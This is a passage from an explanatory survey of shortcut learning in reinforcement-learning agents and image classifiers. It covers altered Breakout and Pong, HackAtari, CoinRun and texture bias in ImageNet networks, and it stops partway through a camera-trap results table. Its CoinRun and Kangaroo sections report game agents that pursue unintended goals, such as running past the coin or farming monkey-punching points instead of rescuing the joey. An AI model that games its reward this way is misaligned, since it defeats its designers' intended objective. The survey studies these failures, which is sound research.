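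Blurring the responses before each stride helped only partly. In one test, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time. A network whose strides were all one pixel was perfectly stable on small images, but it did so by summing each filter's responses over the whole image, which discards their positions. A Breakout agent can't discard positions, because it needs the paddle's position to play. It has to respond to where the ball is relative to the paddle, and neither the filters nor the fully connected layer does this automatically.

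Convolutional networks can learn to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be* (2021). To do this, a Breakout agent would presumably need training games in which the height of the paddle varies. How the screen is presented also matters. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2020), Ye, Khalifa and colleagues found that agents did better on unseen levels of simple arcade games when the view was rotated, cropped and shifted.

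### The paddle experiment

Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the Californian company Vicarious AI reported the experiment in *Schema Networks* (2017). They wrote their own version of Breakout so that they could alter it. They trained A3C on the standard layout, then tested it zero-shot, meaning on changed games with no further training. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network.

The experiment used two kinds of A3C agent. One received only the colour image, while the other also received 34 layers, each the size of the screen. Four of these layers showed what type of object each pixel belonged to, and 30 showed the positions of the individual pixels that made up the paddle.

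The table gives the average score per game, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Scores can be negative because the agent loses points when it misses the ball.

| Version of the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Paddle raised by a few pixels | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
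| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

In the random-target game, when the ball hits the single group of bricks, the group disappears and reappears somewhere else. The juggling game has no bricks, and the player has to keep three balls in the air. A perfect player would score zero in the juggling game, and the Schema Network came close to that.

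With a raised paddle, the image-only agent scored 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Some games must have gone fairly well and others very badly, so points won and lost nearly cancelled out. The low average therefore doesn't mean that the agent hit almost nothing.

Kansky and colleagues also tested whether the systems had learned which bricks were worth hitting. The systems trained on a game in which hitting bricks of six colours earned a point and hitting bricks of two other colours lost one, with the harmful bricks in random places. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77, the A3C agent with object information 1.55 and the image-only agent −3.80. These differences are less clear than those for the raised paddle, since the standard deviations ranged from 4.30 to 7.55.

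### How the Schema Network represents the game

A Schema Network learns to predict what will happen next in the game and then searches for actions that lead to a reward, rather than learning a policy directly.

Its input is a list of entities, each with a set of yes-or-no attributes. In Breakout, every pixel of every object was an entity. Besides its position, each entity had 53 possible attributes: 21 for the parts of a brick, 30 for the parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball.

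A schema is a small rule that predicts one attribute, or a reward, from a few conditions that must all hold. For example, the paddle will move left if the player chooses "left" and the space to its left is empty. Several schemas can predict the same attribute, and any one of them is enough to make it true. If schema k is active with probability p(k), the probability that the attribute becomes true is

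$$1 - \prod_k \left(1 - p(k)\right)$$

A default rule keeps an object where it is when no schema predicts that it will move.

Kansky and colleagues looked for a set of schemas that made few prediction errors and used few conditions. The best possible set is too hard to compute, so their program added schemas one at a time. Each new schema had to predict events that the earlier ones had missed, without making any false predictions on the training data.

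The conditions in a schema concern an entity and its near neighbours, wherever they are on the screen, so a rule about a ball bouncing off a paddle works just as well when the paddle is higher. To choose its actions, the program looks ahead for rewards that seem possible, then works backwards from the soonest one to find the moves that would produce it. If it can't find any, it tries the next reward.

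The Schema Network needed no further training when only the layout changed, because it had already learned the rules it needed. Kansky and colleagues also compared it with a Progressive Network, which adds a new copy of A3C for each new task and connects it to the earlier copies. Both systems had 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, then 45,000 more with the wall in place. The Progressive Network needed much of that second period to adapt.

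### How much the scores show

The paper's biggest gap is that it gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't calculate how far the score fell when the paddle moved. The image-only agent would have lost nearly all of its score if it had scored about 36 before the move, as the Schema Network did, while the agent with object information would have lost nothing if it had scored only 11.

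Vicarious did report baselines for a similar test in its own version of Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at aliens from behind bunkers. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), an article on the company's website, reports that raising the bunkers by 3% reduced A3C's average from 44.2 to 34.5. That drop of about a fifth is notable but far from a collapse. The Schema Network's average fell from 46.5 to 45.4.

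Another concern is that Vicarious' A3C agent trained on just 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) reports that an A3C agent needed 43 million frames, more than 200 times as many, to reach about 300 points on the Atari game. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Vicarious' game may have been much easier to learn. Still, without a baseline we can't rule out that Vicarious' agent was a weak player.

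The A3C scores average the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Network's average all five. This favours A3C, so it cannot explain A3C's poor results. But it hides how much the runs differed, and Kansky and colleagues mention that A3C trained less reliably on a smaller version of the game.

The Schema Network had a different advantage. It received a list of objects that another program had already identified, so it never had to find the paddle in an image. The A3C agent with object information is a fairer comparison, and it scored higher than the image-only agent when the paddle was raised. But its extra information came as more screen-sized grids, so a network with position-specific weights could still respond wrongly when the paddle's pixels appeared in new rows.

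Vicarious suggested in its paper on that comparison that object information can improve how well agents like A3C generalise, but called the improvement minor in its website article. The scores don't show which conclusion is right. With the paddle raised, the difference was 10.5 points, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 and no stated number of games. With the wall in place, the agent with object information did slightly worse.

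The raised paddle is also a better test of shortcuts than the other variants, because the old way of playing still works almost unchanged. The other variants change what the player has to do. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the player has to aim around it, and in juggling, the player has to choose between three balls. An agent could have learned the intended rule for ordinary Breakout and still do badly at these.

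In the experiment, an A3C agent with modest training played poorly with a raised paddle, at least on average, while a system with a suitable description of the objects played well. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large its effect is.

### How the story became simpler

The Vicarious article, published the same month the paper appeared at a conference, already made the stronger claim that the same A3C agent had reached "expert scores on the original game", but it gave no Breakout score to support this.

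A few months later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the result in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He wrote that DeepMind's Atari system had failed when researchers moved the paddle or inserted a wall, and concluded that it is misleading to credit such systems with concepts like "wall" or "paddle". DeepMind had invented the training method, but Vicarious had trained this agent, on its own version of Breakout and for a fairly short time. Marcus mentioned neither this nor the missing baseline in the passage. He added in a footnote that Schema Networks apparently could not learn many different games the way DeepMind's system could.

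Witty and colleagues cite the same paper's positive result as evidence that agents can cope with unreachable states if they have an appropriate representation. They say that nobody had yet shown this for deep networks that learn from pixels.

### Small visual changes to Atari Breakout

Gamrian and Goldberg provide the baseline that the paddle experiment lacks. They trained A3C on Atari Breakout until it scored 302 points, then changed the picture in four ways without changing the rules. The agent scored 3 points with a brick-sized rectangle added to the background, 0 with a square that occasionally moved between three places, 2 with green lines, and 0 with diagonal lines on the left.

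A person would hardly notice some of these changes, although the green lines hid part of the ball in some frames. None of the four changes moved the paddle, so the results don't directly confirm the 0.60. They show that an agent that had far more training and could certainly play the game can fail almost completely after a small visual change.

Gamrian and Goldberg also tested how well the trained network could adapt through fine-tuning, the usual method, which continues training an existing network on the new task. They tried keeping some layers fixed and resetting others, with up to 60 million frames of training. At best, fine-tuning took as long as training a fresh network. In the game with the extra rectangle, fresh networks reliably passed 300 points, while the pretrained ones struggled to reach 200 in the same time.

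Another fix was to change the agent's input instead of the agent. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a generative adversarial network to turn frames of the altered game into frames of the original. In such a system, one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training required 100,000 frames from the altered game but no matching pairs of images. The original agent scored between 300 and 362 points in the four variants when it played from the translated frames.

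The agent's policy for ordinary Breakout was therefore still intact, and the problem was how the network processed the new images. The scores somewhat overstate the translator's performance, because Gamrian and Goldberg used game scores to choose its best version. The translator sometimes mistakenly left out the ball or some of the bricks, but the agent kept playing. Missing bricks are normal in Breakout, whereas a rectangle in the background never occurs. Whether a change harms the agent's play seems to depend less on its size than on whether the agent has seen anything like it.

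The same pattern appeared in Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game. An agent that scored over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on each of the other three, which have different backgrounds and road widths. Translating the pictures raised its score to 5,350 points on levels two and three and 2,050 on level four. The translator drew every car in red, including the ones worth extra points, so the agent avoided those too.

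### Changing one thing at a time with Toybox

Researchers normally use copies of the original Atari programs, which are difficult to modify. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so that a researcher can pause it at any moment, move a ball or brick, and let the agent continue. They concede that an agent that will only ever play the standard game may as well specialise in it, but they object to broader claims, such as that an agent has learned to plan.

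Two agents learned to play with PPO, another method that adjusts a policy according to its advantages. One averaged 407 points after 10 million training steps, and the other averaged 777 after 50 million, out of a possible 864. Each agent played 30 tests, with one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play in each.

The first test varied the ball's launch angle around the full circle, including many angles that the agents had not seen at the start of a game. Both agents coped well. The better-trained one cleared the level at least once from every angle except the horizontal, where the ball bounces from side to side forever and no player can score. It sometimes had trouble with vertical launches, repeatedly hitting the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle without making progress.

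This success is consistent with the explanation for why raising the paddle defeats the agent. The ball moves at many angles during normal play, so an agent loses points in training if it can handle only a few of them, but the paddle's height never varies, so relying on a single height doesn't lower its score. The better-trained agent was also more robust, which is a reason for caution about results from A3C agents trained on only 200,000 frames.

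The other tests were about aim. When a single brick remained, the agents typically took from about 20 to 400 steps to remove it, depending on its position, with no obvious pattern. Foley and colleagues then tested tunnelling, a strategy in which the player opens a gap at one side of the wall and sends the ball through it to bounce around above the bricks. DeepMind's researchers had suggested in 2015 that their agent was learning to do this. Foley and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, so that one good shot would open a tunnel, and repeated the test for every brick.

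The agents did not take advantage of the nearly finished tunnels. The one with less training tended to send the ball to the right of the screen and the other to the central column, whatever the arrangement of the bricks. In ordinary games, repeatedly hitting the same place eventually opens a tunnel there, which looks like a plan to an observer. The test shows that watching an agent dig a tunnel is not enough to tell whether it was aiming for one. Some agents may still do so, since the test covered only two, neither of them DeepMind's. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reports the same contrast between robust handling of angles and poor use of tunnels.

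Witty and colleagues used the same approach on Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points for covering each stretch of track for the first time. They filled in one stretch before a trained DQN agent began playing. This can't happen in the normal game, but it leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent's reward fell by roughly 90%.

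## What agents rely on in other games

The Breakout agent could rely on the height of its paddle because that height never changed. An agent can also rely on a surface cue that changes, as long as it changes along with the right answer. Pong, another Atari game, contains such a cue.

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen slide up and down and hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle and the game's program controls the other. A player scores a point when the other misses, and the first to 21 wins. To return the ball, the agent has to track its height. It can do this by using the ball itself, as a person would, or the opponent's paddle, because the program makes that paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay.

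### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered this shortcut while building agents whose decisions people can read. Their agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and use these to choose a move. The researchers train a small neural network to choose the moves, then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

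The team then had a random player play the game for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on an Atari screen, so the paddle may be the more dependable signal.

Ordinary agents that learn from pixels had the same weakness. They won by about 16 points on average, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, both these agents and the ones with decision trees did no better than random play. Maps of the pixels that mattered most to the pixel agents had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

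The agents' failure when the opponent was hidden does not by itself prove that they were using its height to judge the ball's. A missing paddle might disrupt an agent just by changing the image, as an irrelevant rectangle in the background did in Breakout. In a second test, the opponent stayed visible but stood still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Every object looked as it had in training, but the opponent's height no longer indicated the ball's. The agents again performed worse, even though this opponent is easier to beat.

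Seeing what the tree used also allowed the team to repair the agent. They deleted the opponent from the list of objects, along with some details that Pong doesn't require, and trained again. The new agents didn't need the shortcut to score well. They won by 17.5 points on average, compared with 17.2 for the old ones, and could still play when the opponent was invisible.

### Why an easier game is a fairer test

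An agent's failure at a harder version of a game may only show a lack of skill, as with the wall and juggling variants of Breakout. If the new version is no harder, the intended rule should still work, so a large drop in score needs another explanation.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of Atari games altered on this principle. They count a change as a simplification if people's scores stay the same or rise. The original games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in memory while the game runs. For example, it holds the Pong opponent still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. It reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect this, then overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

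HackAtari has more than 224 variants of over 33 games. These are some of them:

| Game | What the player normally does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | gets a chicken across a busy road | the cars stand still |
| Kangaroo | climbs to a captive joey past monkeys that punch and throw coconuts | the monkeys and coconuts are gone |
| Frostbite | jumps between drifting blocks of ice | the blocks line up and stay still |
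| Space Invaders | shoots at aliens from behind shields | the shields are one or three pixels further right |
| Breakout | bounces a ball into bricks | the paddle and ball are red |

The Breakout variant tests whether an agent can cope with a paddle and ball that look different. It leaves the paddle at its usual height, so it doesn't repeat the paddle experiment.

Agents have failed even at the Freeway variant in which the cars never move, which a person would find trivial. They may have learned to wait whenever a car is close, which works in normal play because the car soon moves on. In the variant, an agent with that rule could wait forever. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but it would fit the pattern in Pong, where a rule that worked well in training depended on something the designers never thought of as part of the task.

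### How agents and people did on HackAtari

The main comparison covered 17 games, with one to four variants of each. The agents were PPO, DQN, two descendants of DQN, IMPALA (a Google DeepMind agent with a more elaborate network), and several that receive objects instead of plain pixels. According to the main text, all of them trained on the standard games for 200 million frames. That is a thousand times as many as the A3C agent had in the paddle experiment, so too little training is a much less likely explanation for failure here.

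Delfosse and colleagues expressed the results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an expert human:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{expert}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

They measured random play separately on each variant. In an easier variant, even random moves may score points, and an agent shouldn't get credit for those.

Every agent's average fell significantly on the variants. The researchers also tested people on one variant of each of 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of these variants, while people improved on most of the 15.

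The researchers had picked variants on which most agents did badly, so the 10 out of 15 does not estimate how often agents fail when a game is made easier. An agent can also lose half of a very high score and still play well. IMPALA's average on the full set of variants remained above the level of the human experts. Still, harder games cannot explain these failures, since ordinary people coped with the same changes.

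The human players came from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Each practised one standard game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played the variant for 15. Because the variant always came last, people had the most practice by then and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not learn during the test. Practice therefore probably explains some of the human improvement, though the study doesn't show how much. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole gap between the people, who did better on the variant, and an agent that lost more than half its score.

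The preprint that Delfosse and colleagues posted in May 2025 is inconsistent about the size of its human study. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another. No revised version seems to have settled the number. With either figure, there were only eight or nine people per game. The preprint also gives both 30 and 32 as the number of variants in its main comparison.

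A more recent project from an overlapping group makes it less likely that the results come from altering the old programs' memory. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, including Breakout and Pong, and tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores fell on most modifications, including simplifications. In several games, scores fell even when only the objects' images were swapped and the play was unchanged.

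The same paper warns that a modification can change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. Some of the HackAtari variants have this problem. In River Raid, the player flies a jet and normally earns points by shooting targets, but one variant allows shots only at obstacles that the jet can't avoid. An agent that had learned exactly what its designers wanted would still have to find a new way to score. The Pong and Freeway variants are better evidence, because the player's task stays the same and the game only gets easier.

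### What a list of objects does and does not fix

The raised-paddle experiment of 2017 gave hope that agents would generalise if they received objects instead of pixels. Later results only partly support this. On HackAtari, agents with decision trees lost the least performance, about 20% overall. Object-based agents coped with colour changes but still failed on many rule changes.

The guided agents' success with colour owes little to learning. In the 2024 work on Pong, the researchers removed colour values from these agents' inputs in all nine games they studied, so the agents couldn't depend on colour. Likewise, the Pong agent stopped relying on the opponent once the opponent was removed from its inputs. But someone had to know that the agents could do without colour and the opponent. Colour can matter in other games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where it distinguishes the dangerous ghosts from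 the vulnerable ones.

The HackAtari comparison is also somewhat uneven. Its appendix lists only 40 million training frames for the agents that received masks or separate layers showing the objects, a fifth of the number in the main text.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, identified a more specific weakness, which is that these agents usually receive each object's position on the screen. A treasure five pixels to the player's right then produces different numbers at every place where this can happen, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. They replaced the screen position **p** of each object with its position relative to the player:

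$$\Delta \mathbf{p}_i = \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{p}_{\text{player}}$$

If the whole scene moves by **c**, the new difference is (**p**ᵢ + **c**) − (**p**ₚₗₐᵧₑᵣ + **c**), which equals the old one. The agent therefore receives the same numbers and behaves the same way, whatever it has learned. Velocities were treated similarly.

Researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on ten without further training. One kind of agent used a fully connected network with a fixed slot for each object. The other used a transformer, a design that compares the objects in a set with one another and, in this version, ignores their order. The table shows how much of their scores the agents lost.

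| What the agent received | Whole scene shifted | HackAtari variants | Object list reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% | does not apply |
| Screen positions, fully connected | 44% | 62% | 85–93% |
| Relative positions, fully connected | 5% | 7% | 85–93% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 50% | 30% | about 0% |
| Relative positions, transformer | about 1% | 4% | about 0% |

Each design protects only against the change it cancels out. Relative positions protect against shifts but not against a reordered list, while the transformer protects against reordering but not shifts. An object list on its own protects against neither. This may help explain why the Schema Network succeeded with the raised paddle, since it had a relative description of the game as well as a list of objects.

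The pixel agent's 88% loss is the closest of these results to the paddle experiment. The shift trimmed only part of the empty border, so everything on the screen moved together and nothing disappeared.

The same agent's loss of only 7% on the HackAtari variants is harder to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which every agent's average fell significantly. The 2025 study counted only points above random play, whereas Derstroff and colleagues counted from the lowest possible score, so an agent reduced to random play could still appear to keep some of its performance. They also averaged only the middle half of the results, which can hide a complete failure in one or two games. A different choice of variants could matter more than the scoring, so a single percentage for "robustness on HackAtari" means little without a list of the changes tested.

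Relative positions also improved play on the standard games, raising the transformer's normalised score from 0.54 to 1.10, compared with 0.69 for the pixel agent. But a person has to choose the reference object, and performance depends heavily on that choice. In a simple game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per game with positions relative to itself, 20.7 relative to the target, 1.4 relative to a fixed landmark and 0.7 relative to an irrelevant moving object. In all four versions, the relative positions stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so the large gain must come from a description that makes the right response easy to learn.

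These agents also got nearly perfect information about the objects from the game's memory. An agent that has to find objects in a picture will sometimes miss one. In the 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects at random 5% of the time and added position errors of about three pixels during training. Agents with neural networks still learned to play about as well as before, except in Kangaroo.

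### Training on many levels

Researchers can also vary the game and leave the agent's input alone. Atari games repeat the same few screens, so Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game called CoinRun that can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. Each level is determined by a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on one set of seeds and test it on others. With enough levels and training, agents learned to play nearly perfectly on all levels.

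The Procgen benchmark extends the idea to 16 games, whose levels differ in layout, appearance and starting positions. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels of a game and testing on unseen ones. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise at roughly that number. In most of the games, agents still did much better on the training levels than on unseen ones. In some of the others, the gap was small only because they played badly on both. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes an easier setting with 200 training levels and 25 million training steps instead of 200 million.

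Since the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, this gap is a sign of overfitting, and training on more levels is a reasonable remedy. But if the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, the additional levels will have it there too.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent tended to miss the coin and carry on to the end of the level. They also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

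Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the new conditions the agent remains competent but does something its designers did not intend. The CoinRun agent could still get past enemies and obstacles, whereas the Breakout agent with the raised paddle could no longer play well. The term "goal" describes the behaviour here, since an agent with only a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs.

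A competent agent can pick up many coins by accident, which makes a plain success rate misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right and then collected 59.13% of the coins after they were moved. A program that moved or jumped to the right at random collected 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept going after passing one. Its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Di Langosco and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by counting the runs in which the agent missed the coin and still reached the end, which excludes runs in which it died on the way.

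The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Nobody could have found the fault by checking the reward, because going to the end and going to the coin earned the same reward on every training level. Kangaroo has the more familiar problem of a faulty reward, as the Tetris program did. The player is supposed to rescue the joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay there. In the 2024 study, an extra reward for moving towards the joey was enough to make the agents with decision trees complete the level. A similar bonus for approaching the coin would change little in CoinRun as long as the coin stayed at the end, because the agent would earn it by running right.

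Varying the coin's position helps because the two rules then no longer earn the same reward. Di Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a larger share of the levels. Agents trained with a larger share were less likely to run past the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

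## Texture, background and word overlap in standard benchmarks

Unlike the designers of CoinRun, who could put the coin wherever they liked, people who build benchmarks from photographs, X-rays or sentences have to use what they can collect. Several of the main datasets of the 2010s contained unplanned surface cues, so networks could score highly by using the texture of an object, the scenery behind an animal, the hospital that took an X-ray or a few telltale words.

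### A cat with an elephant's skin

People can recognise a cat from a line drawing because they rely mainly on shape. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks also relied mainly on shape, with early layers detecting edges and later layers combining them into outlines. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with pictures that combined the shape of one category of object with the texture of another.

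They made the pictures by style transfer, which redraws one image using the surface patterns of another. One picture showed a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of showing a tabby cat. It gave the redrawn version a 63.9% probability of showing an Indian elephant, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

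The full experiment used 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, including bear, bottle and truck. The team built them only from images that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The main measure was the shape bias, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

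$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Shape bias measures a preference rather than an error rate. A cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, and participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. To test whether the preference causes mistakes, researchers need pictures with a clear label but uninformative texture. Geirhos and colleagues made these by rendering every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the texture and mostly preserves the outlines.

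The standard ResNet-50's top five predictions included the right label for 92.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. By the same measure, a second ResNet-50, trained on the repainted pictures, scored 79.0% on new repainted pictures and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, and its shape bias was 81%. The architecture could therefore use shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet had not produced that behavior.

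One reason is that a network hardly needs shape to do well on ImageNet. The team also tested a modified network that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels and combined the evidence from all of them. It couldn't use the outline of an object, yet it scored 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet by the same five-guess measure, compared with 10.0% on the repainted version.

### How cropping and blurring change the preference

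Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first checked whether shape is harder for these networks to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another, and trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

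Hermann and colleagues then looked at data augmentation, the random changes that engineers make to training images to give a network more variety. The usual method crops a random part of each picture, covering from 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it. A small crop from a picture of a dog may contain a lot of fur but little of the dog's outline, so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape. When they cropped from the centre instead, the shape bias of their ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

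Other changes made texture less dependable. The table shows the results as the team added these changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories. These sketches contain shape but very little texture.

| Change to the training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual random crops) | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
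| Distort the colours | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crop no smaller than 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alter more of the pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

By the end, the network classified images by shape more often than by texture, but its ImageNet accuracy had fallen by 5.5 percentage points. This suggests that texture is useful on that benchmark. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that a network has to use texture to tell them apart.

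The results on sketches are a reason not to treat shape bias as a measure of robustness. Almost all the improvement in accuracy on sketches came from the first three changes. After that, shape bias rose from 36.1% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches barely changed.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and raise three objections to the experiment behind it. Style transfer copies colours and small pieces of shape along with the texture, so an answer that seems to follow texture may depend on those instead. It also spreads the new texture over the background, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

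Their alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up its parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of names instead of icons.

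The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network from OpenAI that learned to match images with captions.

| | Outline shuffled | Parts shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
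| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when images had little texture, but lost nearly three quarters of it when the object's parts were broken into pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training greatly reduces this reliance.

Both sets of results can be correct, because a network can give one cue more weight than another and still classify images correctly without it. Suppose a network adds up points for each category and picks the highest total. In a normal photograph of a cat, the shape gives "cat" 2 points, the texture gives it 3, and no other category gets more than 1. Without the texture, "cat" still wins by 2 to 1, and without the shape it wins by 3 to 1. A test that removes one cue at a time would show no dependence on either. But if the cat has an elephant's skin, "elephant"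 wins by 3 to 2. This network would classify by texture whenever the two cues conflict, so its shape bias would be zero.

Which test is more relevant depends on how conditions are likely to change. Removing a cue shows how a network might perform when texture is faint, as in a blurred photograph. Making cues conflict shows how it might perform when texture is clear but misleading, as on a cat-shaped cushion covered in leopard print.

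The removal experiment has its own problem, because its alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured the effects on ImageNet pictures, using almost the same settings as in the main experiment. The smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% must come from this imbalance. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

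Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of small bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would classify much of that as local shape. In both studies, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 relied on small-scale patterns more than people did, and the 2025 results don't show that it needed the outline of the whole object. Like Hermann's earlier results, however, they are evidence against the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture.

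The cues networks relied on also varied with the type of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on other kinds of image, it relied more on colour in most of the medical datasets and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. Texture can be a core feature in such images, since a field or a housing estate has no characteristic outline.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

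Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found a real case of the earlier cows-and-grass example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, they gave a commercial image-recognition service a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". A few pictures can't show how common such failures are, so the team turned to camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when something warm or moving passes.

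Camera traps suit this question because each one stays in the same place and photographs nearly the same background every time, with no photographer choosing the scene. The mix of species differs from one camera to the next, so a network could improve its guesses by recognising the place. For example, if most of the animals at one waterhole are coyotes, "coyote" is a good guess for any blurry animal there.

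The team used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained an Inception v3 network, the design used in the Stanford skin-cancer study, on pictures from ten of the locations. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same ten locations on other days, and on pictures from nine other locations in the same region with much the same animals.

| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
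|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
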